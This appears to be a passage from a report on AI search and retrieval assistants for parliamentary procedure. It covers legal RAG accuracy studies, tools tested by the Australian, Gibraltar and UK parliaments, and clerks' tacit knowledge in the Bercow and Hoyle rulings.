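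Lawyers distinguish a precedent by showing that the earlier case differs from the present one in a way that matters. A summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Lloyd Francis 1984* could easily mislead a search. According to the summary, the House can debate a motion similar in substance to a bill it has already decided in the same session. The wording is very close to the question about repeated motions, but the case concerned a motion and a bill. The Acting Speaker relied on a passage in Erskine May, which says that the two are unlikely to raise substantially the same question because a motion can only support legislation in general terms. The rule for two bills is different. In Hansard (1951), the Speaker explains that members may present several similar bills, but once the House has decided on one, another with substantially the same provisions does not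 proceed.

People may also disagree about which differences matter. In March 2019 Policy Exchange, a British think tank, accepted that the same-question rule had good precedents but argued against using it to stop a third vote. It argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed since the second vote, because the House had since voted on leaving without a deal and on extending the deadline. An assistant that reported only the rule would leave out the main argument against applying it.

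Superseded rules are hard to spot if the old and new texts share most of their wording. Parliament of Australia sets out two versions of a House of Representatives rule against anticipating a later discussion. The old version covered any subject on the Notice Paper, the list of pending business, and required the Speaker to consider whether the matter was likely to come up within a reasonable time. The new version covers only subjects that the House expects to debate on the same or the next sitting day. A member who mentioned a subject due for debate in two weeks might have broken the old rule but would not break the new one. The two texts would probably get similar scores, so the software needs the dates on which each applied.

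The most common error is that the search misses a passage containing an exception, like the new session in the table. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* argues that precision matters especially in law, because incorrect information can do more harm than an omission. This distinction is doubtful for procedure. "The motion cannot return" is correct as far as it goes, but it is bad advice for a member who could wait for the next session.

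A gap in the record of rulings is especially hard to interpret. Bercow said that no Speaker had intervened under the same-question rule since 1920, although the Speaker applied a similar rule to a bill in 1951. An assistant that found no recent ruling might conclude that the rule had lapsed. Bercow attributed the gap to general compliance, and noted that officials had often disallowed bills under the rule before they reached the House. A search program would not distinguish this gap from a similar one in the Australian Senate, which reflects a more liberal practice. According to Parliament of Australia's *Motions and questions*, the Senate has not applied its same-question rule for many years, and identical text can count as a different question if the context has changed or time has passed.

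The absence of an objection is also easy to mistake for permission. On 18 March, Kate Hoey pointed out that the House had voted in January and again the previous week on extending the Brexit deadline, and asked why the rule had not applied. Bercow replied that he had received no advice about a breach at the time and that nobody had asked him to rule. The votes are therefore weak evidence that a Speaker would have allowed the second one if someone had objected.

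### What accuracy studies have measured

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, is the best-known early test of RAG in a neighbouring field. It examined three legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, with GPT-4 for comparison. LexisNexis had promised that its "linked legal citations are hallucination-free", a claim that covers the citations but not the legal conclusions. The study also mentions a 2024 report that the LexisNexis tool had cited cases decided in 2025.

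More recent tests of legal tools have found large differences between systems. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states, for which government attorneys had spent months compiling the answers. Westlaw's AI tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. A standard RAG system had scored 70% in earlier work, and STARA, a more specialised system, reached 83%. The researchers found that many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions the attorneys had missed, and put its real accuracy at 92%. This suggests that good design matters a lot and that an expert answer key can be wrong.

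The earlier work, *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), shows the kind of mistake involved more clearly. In one comparison, its RAG system found 80.6% of the real requirements, but only 56.7% of the requirements it reported were real. (These figures are recall and precision for the final answers, not for the search results.) Retrieval helped the models find provisions much more than it helped them judge whether a provision answered the question. Some prompts also included an instruction to answer "False" if no citation seemed relevant. This may be sensible for a survey of statutes, but in a procedural assistant it would turn a failed search into a statement that no rule exists.

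To measure how much better retrieval would help, researchers have to test the search separately, because a model may give a correct answer from its training even if the search failed, as *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) points out. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested combinations of search and language models on 100 difficult questions, using 4,876 passages from a manual on criminal charges in Victoria. The best embedding model raised retrieval accuracy by 34 points on average and the correctness of answers by 17.5 points. They conclude that many apparent inventions are failures of retrieval, and that retrieval limits how well many systems can perform. Both work for Isaacus, which makes this embedding model, so independent confirmation would be useful.

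El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, also found that the quality of the search matters. Simply inserting documents improved GPT-4o's score on multiple-choice questions by less than 1%, while a system designed for the regulations improved it by nearly 12% in relative terms. The search was about 97% accurate, though on a measure the researchers defined themselves.

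However, a model can cite the wrong provision even when the right one has been retrieved. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) used questions and official answers from examinations published by Poland's Ministry of Justice. Even with the right provision in its input, the model cited correctly at most 70.3% of the time. The test checked only the article, although 69% of the reference provisions specified a smaller subdivision, so the share of fully correct citations may be lower. The paper advises against using the system as a source of legal answers. Citing the wrong subdivision would also matter in a parliament, where a rule and its exception may be two paragraphs of one standing order.

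Two of the studies used parliamentary texts. Pellet and colleagues tested their system on 438 questions, each of which needed two documents, usually a debate and a newspaper article. A basic search had an average recall of 37.7% in its first three results, and their method raised this to 53.7%. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.1%, although the same language model wrote and marked the answers. These scores are low, but the questions were hard and the texts came from scans of nineteenth-century print.

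Tritella and colleagues compared ParliamentRAG with NotebookLM on 15 policy topics. Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Overall satisfaction was almost equal, at 4.24 and 4.27 out of 5, and no difference in the ratings was statistically significant. NotebookLM worked from passages that ParliamentRAG's own search had mostly selected, so the comparison tests the writing but shows little about the search. ParliamentRAG used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and a newer model would probably write better answers.

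None of these studies tested a system on parliamentary procedure. The French and Italian systems answered questions about what politicians and newspapers had said, and the others dealt with general legal research, statutes, contracts, privacy policies, a criminal law manual or technical regulations. Their percentages cannot be applied to questions such as whether a motion is in order. A proper test would need past procedural questions, the rules in force on each date, and answers from clerks. It would also need a way to mark cases where more than one ruling was defensible, which a yes-or-no answer key does not provide.

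## Tools that parliaments have tested or adopted

Parliaments mostly report using artificial intelligence for transcription, translation and summaries. Tools for procedure are much rarer. The Australian House of Representatives and the Gibraltar Parliament each have a public online assistant that searches standing orders and records of past practice. The UK House of Commons uses a narrower tool to find repeated questions, and India has announced a chatbot that would retrieve procedural rules. None of these parliaments appears to have published an accuracy figure for its tool, so the evidence is mostly the institutions' own descriptions.

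| Tool | Intended users | What it searches | What it returns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian House chatbot | Visitors to the House's procedure website, including staff | Standing orders, the House's manual, procedural digests from 2008 | Answers in prose | Public test version in February 2026 |
| Gibraltar Parliament search | The public, researchers and members | Hansard from 1969, Speakers' rulings, standing orders | Passages, facts, quotations and summaries | Live since March 2026 |
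| UK Table Office feature | Staff who process written questions | Earlier written questions | A list of similar questions | In use since May 2026 |
| Indian Parliament chatbot | Members and officials | Procedural rules and documents | Answers to queries | Announced in March 2025 |

### An experimental chatbot in Australia

The Australian House of Representatives publishes its standing and sessional orders on a website that was still in public beta testing in February 2026. The site includes a chatbot, whose page, *Ask about procedure*, then listed the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic.

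The chatbot can search the standing orders, the manual *House of Representatives Practice*, and the Procedural Digests, which supply recent examples and go back to 2008. Users choose which of these it searches, and the default is the standing orders alone. The House advises that searching a single source will generally produce the quickest and most accurate answers.

The choice of sources can change the answer. Suppose a new member asks whether it is in order to quote somebody else's insult. The standing orders forbid offensive words, but the rule about quoting them is in the manual. With the default setting, the chatbot would not search the manual, and an answer from the standing orders alone could look complete. The member would have to know that the standing orders cover only part of the subject, and a new member might not. If every source is switched on, the far longer manual and digests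 could crowd out the standing orders. A ruling from before 2008 will turn up only if the manual mentions it.

The Australian House of Representatives' website helps readers follow changes to the rules. The House updated the text there with an insert dated 4 February 2026, which replaced one issued only eleven weeks earlier, and marked each affected order with an "Amended" or "Added" badge.

The House calls the chatbot experimental and intends it only as a research aid. It explains that procedure requires people to interpret formal rules alongside established practice and the current parliamentary environment, and that generative AI "is not currently very good at these judgements and nuances". It also warns that answers may be incomplete, or plausible but wrong. The House advises users to check every answer against the source documents and to ask the Clerk's Office, or other senior staff of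 the House's department, for definitive advice.

The warning is the House's opinion of the models available in early 2026, and the House has not published tests to support it. Models have improved quickly since then, so both the model and the wording of the warning may already have changed. A newer model might well reason better from the manual, but it would still have no access to rulings that the site had not indexed.

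Despite the label "research aid", the chatbot gives procedural advice whenever it tells a user whether a particular remark was in order.

### Gibraltar's search of rulings and debates

The Gibraltar Parliament launched a search tool on 25 March 2026. It covers every Hansard record since 1969, along with Speakers' rulings and standing orders, so that users can find procedural precedents that previously required manual research. The press release appears in InfoGibraltar's *El Parlamento de Gibraltar lanza una nueva herramienta digital de búsqueda* (2026) in both Spanish and English. The English original is authoritative, and the Spanish translation omits the Speakers' rulings.

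The tool finds relevant sections, picks out dates, figures and exact quotations, and summarises debates. The Parliament describes it as a "read-only analytical assistant" that cannot draft speeches, communications or any other original text. This restriction is meant to keep the official record as the only source of truth.

These limits are sensible, but the claim that the tool analyses content "without adding new or original material" is hard to reconcile with its summaries. A summary is new text, and writing one requires choosing what to leave out. That choice matters more for rulings than for most debates, because a summary that omits the reason for a ruling can misstate the precedent. The press release does not name the model, explain how the Parliament checks that summaries are neutral, or report any test results.

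Both assistants let users search procedural sources directly. The Australian House warns that its assistant is poor at judgement, and Gibraltar's Parliament restricts the kinds of text its assistant may produce, but neither measure prevents users from treating an answer as a ruling.

### Repeated questions at Westminster

The UK House of Commons has given software a much smaller task, and far more information about it is public. The Table Office, a team of clerks and other staff, checks members' written questions to ministers against the House's rules before they go to departments. One rule, in Erskine May, bars a question that a minister has already answered or refused to answer, unless circumstances have changed.

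If there seems to be a problem with a question, the office "cards" it, meaning it invites the member to discuss it. The name comes from the postcards the office used to send through the internal mail. Members usually withdraw a duplicate question once it is carded.

The number of questions has grown quickly. Sarah Davies, the Clerk Assistant of the House, reports in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026) that daily totals reached more than 500 over the previous six months, against a historical average of around 300. Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) puts the figure at over 600 per sitting day by late 2025, more than double the long-term average. Farrah Bhatti, who runs the Table Office, told the Procedure Committee in June that 500 or 600 questions had been unusual when she started in September 2025 but now felt very normal,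 and that 800 had come in on one recent Monday (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a third-party summary of letters between the office and the committee, attributes a quarter of all questions to 13 members. One member tabled 2,866 questions in 2025, more than half of them during recesses, when there is no limit on electronic submissions. During that summer's recess, members submitted 4,641 questions, and the office processed 3,695 of them.

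Duplicates are easy to miss because several people process questions separately, so the person editing a question today may never have seen the matching one that a colleague edited last month. Before the new feature, staff relied on older search tools and their memory of similar questions. Nick Beech, the office's acting deputy head, recalled a manager telling him ten years ago that 30 good questions made a good contribution to the team, and he said the figure is now 130.

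### From an editing tool to a search tool

Developers spent several months on a pilot, initially to see whether they could add an automatic editing tool to the office's existing systems. Davies reports that the pilot produced a new form of semantic search that made duplicates much easier to spot, but that developers made less progress on the editing tool. The team eventually dropped the tool and instead, as an emergency measure, reduced the number of rules it applied to questions.

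Davies does not explain what held the editing tool back. An example from the Procedure Committee hearing shows why editing is harder than finding a match. A member had asked how much a department had spent "on funding terrorism". The question implied wrongdoing, so the office needed to know the basis for it. Beech suspected the member had a particular organisation in mind and would have liked to suggest asking whether the department had funded it. A language model could easily reword the question this way, but somebody would still have to ask the member which organisation it was.

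The search feature went from trials to daily use in about half a year. In November 2025 the House of Commons Commission, which is responsible for running the House, said that trials in the Table Office were not yet in "live" use, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025). Staff were testing the feature in April 2026, and in May the House added it to EQM, the system the office uses to edit and process questions. According to the Commission's description in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), the feature lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to the new one, and staff then assess whether the rule on questions already answered applies.

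Retrieval and advice are clearly separate here. The software returns a list, and a person decides whether to card the question. Bhatti told the committee that the feature had certainly helped. She gave an example from her team, in which a member tabled 16 questions on one sitting day and seven repeated the member's own questions from the preceding weeks or months. The example confirms that there are duplicates to find, but it does not show how many others the feature missed or how often it listed questions that only looked alike.

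### What an 80% threshold trades off

The 80% similarity figure is a cut-off on a score. It does not mean that the feature is right 80% of the time, or that a question has an 80% chance of being a duplicate. The Commission has not explained how the software calculates the score. Davies describes semantic search, so the figure may be a cosine similarity of 0.8 between two vectors, but the score could also involve word overlap.

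The following table shows the effect of moving the cut-off, using invented figures for a day with 600 questions, 40 of which really repeat earlier ones.

| Threshold | Questions flagged | Real duplicates found | False alarms | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 38 | 112 | 2 |
| 80% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 90% | 25 | 22 | 3 | 18 |

At a threshold of 80%, half of the flagged questions are real duplicates, so precision is 50%. The feature finds 30 of the 40 duplicates, so recall is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 70% would find eight more duplicates but add 82 false alarms. Raising it to 90% would remove nearly all the false alarms but miss eight more duplicates. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

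In the Table Office, a missed duplicate means a department may have to answer the same question twice, which is wasteful, but the member still gets an answer. A false alarm is quick to dismiss if somebody reads both questions carefully. If the reader accepts the match too quickly, the member has to defend a question that was in order. That is a good reason to set the threshold for flagging a match fairly high. A tool that searched for precedents before a Speaker's ruling would need a lower threshold, since missing a single precedent could lead to the wrong ruling.

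Parliamentary questions with almost identical wording can ask for different information. In two invented examples, the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care is asked how many nurses worked in Leeds, in 2024 in one question and in 2025 in the other. With the usual opening, "To ask the Secretary of State", each question has 19 words and 18 of them are the same, so they are about 95% similar by word overlap. Differently worded questions can also overlap in meaning. A single answer might cover both a question about how many nurses left the health service and one about the turnover of nursing staff, but the two could well score below 80%.

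Even a question identical to an earlier one may be in order, because a department's refusal to answer blocks further questions only for a time. Beech gave the committee the example of the planning application for the Chinese embassy. The department responsible for planning declined to answer questions about it, so the Table Office stopped accepting questions to that department about the planning process. He explained that this block would end once the embassy got its permission, and that all blocks end with the parliamentary session in any case. Bhatti added that her staff often have to work out from the wording of a department's answer whether there is a block at all, and would welcome clearer information from the Government. A similarity score does not show whether a block is in force, so a clerk has to check what has happened since the earlier question.

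### Accuracy and time saved

In August 2026 Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative member, asked the Commission how it had assessed the feature's accuracy. The answer of 11 September, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), gave no accuracy figure. It repeated the 80% threshold and said the Table Office found the feature "a helpful tool" for spotting questions with identical or nearly identical text. Staff also still use the older search tools and remain responsible for reviewing each question. The Table Office offered to demonstrate the feature to any interested member.

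The claim in the answer is modest, and the continued use of other tools suggests the office does not expect the feature to catch everything. But a demonstration shows only that the feature works on the chosen examples. To measure its accuracy, clerks could mark the duplicates in a sample of past questions by hand and compare their marks with the feature's list at several thresholds. The sample would need to include questions the feature had not flagged, because otherwise clerks could count its false alarms but not the duplicates it missed.

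Accounts of the time saved also differ. Davies reports that the new search saves some staff time, but that "readouts of precisely how much vary". She has noticed a wider pattern in which technical teams and users describe the same project differently and value its results differently, and has drafted questions for them to agree on before they start. (The section on governance returns to these.)

Part of the difficulty is deciding whose time to count. When the feature finds a duplicate, somebody in the Table Office still has to card the question and deal with the member's reply. The department benefits more, because it no longer has to write an answer. A study confined to the Table Office might therefore find little benefit even if the feature saved a lot of work elsewhere. The office may also quickly fill any time it gains with other work, since Bhatti said she could absorb two, three or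 four extra clerks instantly.

The share of questions that the office cards is no better as a measure of success. Beech told the committee that the share was historically 25%, then fell to 15% in the 2024–26 session and 6% in the current one. The feature arrived in the current session, but Beech attributed the fall to a conscious choice about how strictly to apply the rules when volumes were so high. Better detection of duplicates would, if anything, lead the office to card more questions.

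The 25% figure is also uncertain. The letters summarised by Beyond the Vote give rates of 12.49% for the 2019–24 Parliament and 16.59% for 2025, so the rate would have risen before its recent fall. Beech may have been referring to an earlier period, or the two sources may count differently. Beech himself called the rate a crude measure.

### Connecting assistants to parliamentary data

Parliaments have also worked on general search tools that could help with procedure. In December 2025 the UK's Parliamentary Digital Service and Faculty, an AI company, completed a proof of concept to make Parliament's data easier to access. It created tools that search parliamentary data, such as a more advanced search of Hansard, and connected them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

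MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *AI tools in research work* (brynmrgn, 2026), a set of slides for research colleagues, compares it to USB-C, the connector that fits many devices. A developer writes a small program, called a server, for one source such as Hansard. Any assistant that supports MCP can then search the source through that server, so the developer does not have to build a separate connection for each assistant.

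The standard makes sources easier to reach, but it does not make the search more accurate or check what the model writes. An MCP server could still return superseded standing orders. The slides include a better safeguard in an example about casework for constituents. The software asks where the person lives before it searches, because rules differ between the nations of the UK. A procedural assistant could similarly ask which House and which date a question concerns.

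In April 2026 Davies reported that Parliament was still agreeing the next steps and that staff would explore using the same approach to provide access to all public parliamentary data. The project therefore shows what the UK Parliament might build but is not yet a procedural service. The same applies to the new semantic search of Hansard, in which Davies sees "tremendous potential".

Outside developers have connected AI assistants to parliamentary data without waiting for an official connection. PyPI's *UK Parliament MCP Server*, the page for a free software package, suggests that users ask an assistant to search Erskine May for references to Speakers' rulings. Another version of the page, PyPI's *(Unofficial) UK Parliament MCP Server*, offers 209 tools for parliamentary data and states that Parliament does not endorse or support the project. A member who used the package would get text from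 official sources through an assistant that no clerk had checked.

Parlex, the Government's search tool, indexes new parliamentary documents every day. According to DSIT, it can give the language model information about the user's role or task along with the search results. This may produce more useful briefings for a department. A parliament would have reason to be careful with the same feature, because members of different parties should get the same answer to the same procedural question.

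### Plans and partial evidence elsewhere

In March 2025 the secretariat of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, signed an agreement with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology on a set of AI projects called Sansad Bhashini. Press Information Bureau's *Lok Sabha Secretariat and MeitY Sign MoU* (2025) describes plans for a chatbot on the Parliament's website to help members and officials retrieve "critical procedural rules and documents". More than a year later, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's bulletin *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* described the Indian Parliament's AI work as interpretation, translation and transcription. It did not mention the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot has gone beyond the plan.

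The IPU also collects "use cases" from parliaments, which can easily give the impression that more tools exist than do. A use case describes how a system should work, and the IPU distinguishes it from a case study of an actual project. For example, the IPU's *Parliamentary debate assistant* describes a system that would search regulations, motions, bills and transcripts of sittings, all of which could bear on procedure. The system would need human validation at all times. It would also draw on the language model's own knowledge, which is risky for procedural questions.

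Bahrain's upper house, the Shura Council, has an assistant that is less clearly linked to procedure. The IPU's *Automated assistant for parliamentary query resolutions* (2024) describes a chatbot for members and staff that was then limited to the constitution and legislative reference documents. If it found nothing, it was to suggest another wording and save the failed query for future training. A list of failed queries can also reveal gaps in the corpus. The use case includes search times and user satisfaction among its measures of success but gives no results. The Council has since launched Senad, an assistant that supports research in Arabic. The IPU's bulletin does not describe it as a source of procedural advice.

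The evidence from Brazil is also incomplete. IPU's *Retrieval of relevant documents for the lawmaking expert handling an MP's demand* (2024) describes a Chamber of Deputies system that supports drafting and research. When a member asks for a new bill, it gives experts at least 12 similar bills or past requests. A Brazilian presentation by Lima comes closer to procedure because it covers points of order, after showing how to turn legal texts into embeddings. Lima recommends embedding a text at several levels, from the whole document down to single items in a list. In his example, this produces 46 units, compared with 11 from a flat approach. This could help a search find both a short proviso and the rule around it. The presentation explains a method but does not establish that clerks in Brazil use it to answer points of order.

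The Federal National Council of the United Arab Emirates has a much broader programme, with more than 24 planned experiments and use cases. *Institutional Architecture for AI in Parliamentary Work* (Alnuaimi, 2026) describes tools for assessing legislation, writing minutes, researching policy and modelling members' behaviour. None of its examples gives procedural advice. Alnuaimi says that many discussions of parliamentary AI "focus narrowly on chamber procedure", but the projects parliaments have described seem to focus mostly on other work.

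Members can also get procedural advice from AI tools that their parliament has not provided. On 25 September 2026, a member across the aisle loudly heckled Scott Reid, a Conservative member of the Canadian House of Commons, while he was asking a question. Reid asked an AI tool which standing order the heckling broke, so that he could report it to the clerk. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) does not name the tool or give its answer, so it is unclear whether the tool identified the right rule. Such use may be common. When 23 parliaments met in Rome in May 2026 to compare their work on AI, they reported widespread "shadow use", which usually means using tools that an institution has not approved.

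## What clerks know that the written record does not contain

A procedural assistant can search only its corpus, while clerks also know things that nobody has written down. In *What was the problem with House of Commons Standing Orders*, Paul Evans (2024) draws on 38 years of work in the House to describe its standing orders as a hodgepodge of inventions, unexplained assumptions and silences that does not amount to an instruction book. He thinks a person needs an encyclopaedic knowledge of Erskine May, and ideally plenty of real-time experience, to advise well. Software can store all of Erskine May if copyright allows. Experience is harder to supply, and the degree of difficulty depends on why it has not been written down.

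### Theories of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a familiar face in a crowd but usually cannot explain how. Polanyi thought they rely on many small clues while attending to the whole. He argued that focusing on each clue can spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about her fingers. He also thought that written rules could not replace a skill, because applying a rule well is itself a skill. A clerk might sense from the hour, the wording of a question and the member's recent speeches that the member's real aim is to delay a vote, but be unable to list those clues afterwards.

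In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins gave three reasons why such knowledge stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that somebody else needs it. The UK Parliament's modelling team encountered this when it needed Mr Korris to explain a step that nobody else could. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Equations can describe how a bicycle stays upright, but nobody learns to ride by reading them. A clerk uses something like it to catch a mumbled objection in a noisy chamber and whisper a reply in time.

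Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires a feel for how drivers in a particular country behave. For a clerk, the nearest equivalent is a sense of what members of all parties will currently accept as fair. Collins thought machines could in principle take over the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge, but that nobody knew how to give them the collective kind.

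Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi were more interested in writing tacit knowledge down. *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) draws its evidence from Japanese firms, not parliaments. In its best-known case, a developer of a bread-making machine trained with a hotel baker, noticed that the baker twisted the dough as he stretched it, and helped the engineers reproduce the movement.

The book describes four ways in which knowledge changes form. In a clerk's office, a trainee might pick up habits by sitting beside an experienced colleague, which Nonaka and Takeuchi call socialisation. The colleague might then write a note explaining a piece of advice (externalisation), and an editor might merge the note with others into a manual (combination). A new clerk might use the manual until she no longer needs to open it (internalisation). Retrieval-augmented generation mostly performs combination,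 so it depends on someone having written the note.

This scheme is more optimistic than Polanyi's, since it assumes that people can generally convert tacit knowledge with enough effort. It worked for the baker's twist, which was a single movement that an attentive observer could see, but much of a clerk's work is harder to observe.

### What clerks do with a question

A clerk often has to work out first what the member wants to achieve. In late 2018 the law required the Government to bring motions about the Brexit agreement to the House of Commons, and some of these could be "neutral" motions, which only ask the House to consider a matter. Standing Order No. 24B does not allow amendments to neutral motions, so if a member had asked an assistant whether members could amend one, the correct answer would have been no.

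But Dominic Grieve, a Conservative backbencher, found a way round this, as former clerk Simon Patrick (2019) explains in *What are Business of the House motions in the House of Commons*. A Business of the House motion sets special rules for a particular debate. On 4 December 2018 Grieve amended one so that Standing Order No. 24B would not apply to the Brexit motions. Patrick does not mention whether a clerk suggested the amendment, but a member gets this kind of answer only by explaining the aim as well as asking the question.

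The text of an amendment does not always show what it is for, and the House's rules allow for this. The standing order of 1919 that let the Speaker select amendments, in the version published by UK Parliament, also let the Speaker ask a member to explain the object of an amendment, to help the Speaker "form a judgement upon it".

Timing matters too, because advice is little use once the Speaker has answered. On 9 January 2019 Speaker Bercow faced a long series of points of order about another of Grieve's amendments. Hansard shows some of the help that the Clerk of the House, Sir David Natzler, gave him as he spoke. Kevin Foster asked which took precedence, the 21 days the Act gave the Government to return to the House or the three sitting days in the amendment. Bercow replied that the Clerk had just told him from his seat that 21 days was a maximum, so a shorter limit did not conflict with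 the Act. A search could have found the section of the Act, but someone had to recognise immediately which word in it mattered.

Other advice has to come well before a sitting. The Society of Clerks-at-the-Table's *The Table* (2025), the annual journal of Commonwealth clerks, includes an account by Carlos August-Phillips, an official of the Isle of Man's parliament, of a bill on assisted dying. The parliament's lower branch expected many amendments, so members received a schedule in advance explaining how it would handle them. The upper branch later questioned the bill's sponsor, a member of the lower branch, under a seldom-used Act of 1961. Software could easily find that Act for somebody who asked whether a member of one branch needed authority to give evidence to the other, but thinking to ask that question takes experience.

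Experience can also teach a clerk when not to use a source. The journal's editorial introduces an article by a former Clerk of the Canadian House of Commons on the dangers of relying on another jurisdiction's approach to procedure. Erskine May contains many passages that look relevant to Canadian questions, and a semantic search would return them even if Canadian practice had diverged.

Clerks also have to keep the trust of members who want opposite things. When the House paid tribute to Natzler in February 2019, after 44 years' service, Richard Graham said he understood that Natzler used to pass junior clerks a slip of paper reading "K.Y.M.S.", for "keep your mouth shut" (Parallel Parliament, *Retirement of the Clerk of the House Debate*, 2019). The story is second-hand, but it fits Polanyi's point about rules, because a junior clerk who has been given this rule still has to learn when to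 break it.

That trust was under strain at the time. The House of Commons' *Statement on the impartial relationship between clerks and Members of Parliament* (21 January 2019) said that a Sunday Times front page had misrepresented how clerks work with members, and explained that clerks help members of all viewpoints to draft bills, motions and amendments. A clerk may therefore know what two rival groups are planning and must advise each without revealing or using what the other has said. This discretion keeps much of the best evidence about clerks' reasoning out of any corpus.

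### The Grieve amendment of January 2019

The amendment that caused the points of order on 9 January concerned the timetable for Brexit. The Government wanted to resume the withdrawal agreement debate it had abandoned in December. The House's order of 4 December governed that debate. Paragraph 9 allowed only ministers to move a motion to vary the order, and required the Speaker to put the question on any such motion "forthwith". Grieve's amendment proposed that a minister would have to table a further motion within three sitting days if the House rejected the agreement. Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House* (2019) gives the text.

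Bercow selected the amendment. He read "forthwith" as ruling out debate, and observed that the order did not mention amendments. This is a reasonable reading in ordinary English, where "forthwith" means "immediately". A language model given only paragraph 9 might well have produced the same reading.

"Forthwith" had a special meaning, however, which Evans traces to 1881. That year Speaker Brand ended a 41-hour sitting that Irish members were prolonging, and a fortnight later he issued a set of urgency rules. In one of them he explained that when his rules required a question to be put forthwith, "no amendment, adjournment or debate shall be allowed". Later standing orders did not always repeat the explanation. In 1971 a revision committee recommended using "forthwith" alone throughout, on the grounds that everyone knew what it meant.

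This is an unusual form of relational tacit knowledge. The House had written the meaning down and then removed it, because the people who used the rules at the time did not need it. By 2024 the word appeared 137 times in the standing orders.

A good search could have recovered the meaning of "forthwith". Jacob Rees-Mogg read out a passage on page 458 of Erskine May, which described such questions as put "forthwith without any possibility of amendment". Sir Bernard Jenkin pointed to the standing order on delegated legislation, where members had always taken the word to exclude amendments. An assistant with these sources should have advised that nobody could amend the Government's motion. Peter Bone told the House that the Table Office had given him this advice when he wanted to table an amendment. *What does John Bercow's unprecedented action mean for Brexit* (Bush, 2019), a New Statesman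 article published that day, also reported that, by precedent, motions of this type could not be amended.

Iain Duncan Smith recalled that over some 25 years clerks had told him categorically that he could not amend a Business of the House motion. But according to Patrick, these motions are normally open to debate and amendment, and members proposed amendments to them in January 2008 and December 2018. The restriction applies only if an earlier order or a standing order imposes it. Duncan Smith was probably remembering advice about restricted motions, because he went on to ask Bercow about "forthwith" motions. If a clerk had recorded that advice in one line, without the circumstances, an automated assistant could have repeated it years later to a member who was free to propose an amendment.

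The Speaker still had to decide whether to follow the established meaning. Bercow told the House that "precedent does not completely bind", because otherwise procedure would never change. Members who disliked the amendment could vote against it. James Cleverly suggested leaving such a decision for a less contentious time, and Bercow replied that he had to make it there and then. The House agreed to the amendment by 308 votes to 297.

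Critics thought Bercow had broken the rules. *Brexit and the Speaker of the House of the Commons* (2019), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, describes his decision as flatly contradicting them and going against the advice of his senior clerks. *Brexit’s future is in John Bercow’s hands*, from the think tank Institute for Government, concludes that he did not consider himself bound by precedent or convention. Yet less than ten weeks after that decision, Bercow relied heavily on old precedents in his same-question ruling. Anyone trying to infer from his rulings how much weight he gave to precedent would have had to reconcile the two decisions.

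The clerks' part in the decision is mostly hidden. Bercow refused to publish Natzler's advice and would neither confirm nor deny that he had departed from it. He did say that after he had decided, the Clerk undertook to advise him further on handling the matter. So a clerk's work may continue after the Speaker has decided, whatever the clerk thought of the decision. David Lammy warned that dragging impartial officials into public arguments had often ended badly for them.

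The ruling also left its scope unclear. Duncan Smith asked whether backbenchers could now amend any "forthwith" motion, and Rees-Mogg asked about the standing order on disorderly conduct, which uses the same word. Bercow promised to reflect. Eight days later the Procedure Committee, which is responsible for the House's rules, published its *Letter from the Chair of the Committee to the Speaker* (2019) about the proceedings. PoliticsHome's *Top Commons official defends Speaker over bullying claims* reports that Natzler, in an interview shortly before he retired, called on Bercow to clarify the ruling. An assistant could easily have found the ruling the next morning, but it could not have found out what the ruling allowed.

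### Speaker Hoyle's selection of February 2024

Opposition days are the 20 days in each session when parties other than the Government choose the subject of debate. On most motions the House votes on amendments first. Under that sequence, a government with a majority could replace an opposition party's words before anyone had voted on them. Standing Order No. 31 reverses the sequence, so the House votes on the opposition's motion before the Government's amendment.

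On 21 February 2024 the Scottish National Party (SNP) used its opposition day to debate a motion on Gaza. The Government and Labour, the largest opposition party, each tabled an amendment. Speaker Hoyle selected both and let Labour move its amendment before a minister had spoken. The Clerk of the House, Tom Goldsmith, wrote to him the same day to record that the decision departed from a long-established convention. The public can rarely read a Clerk's opinion on a live dispute, but the House of Commons (2024) published this letter.

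Goldsmith explained that the first vote was now likely to be on Labour's amendment, and that the House might never vote on the SNP's motion. He quoted a minister who said in 1979 that the special arrangements were there to give the opposition a vote on its own motion. In the Speaker's favour, he wrote that no standing order specifically ruled out the decision, that the Speaker had discretion over amendments and the order of speakers, and that the Speaker was trying to offer the House the widest choice on a subject of immense importance. Goldsmith wrote that the decision was "one for you to make".

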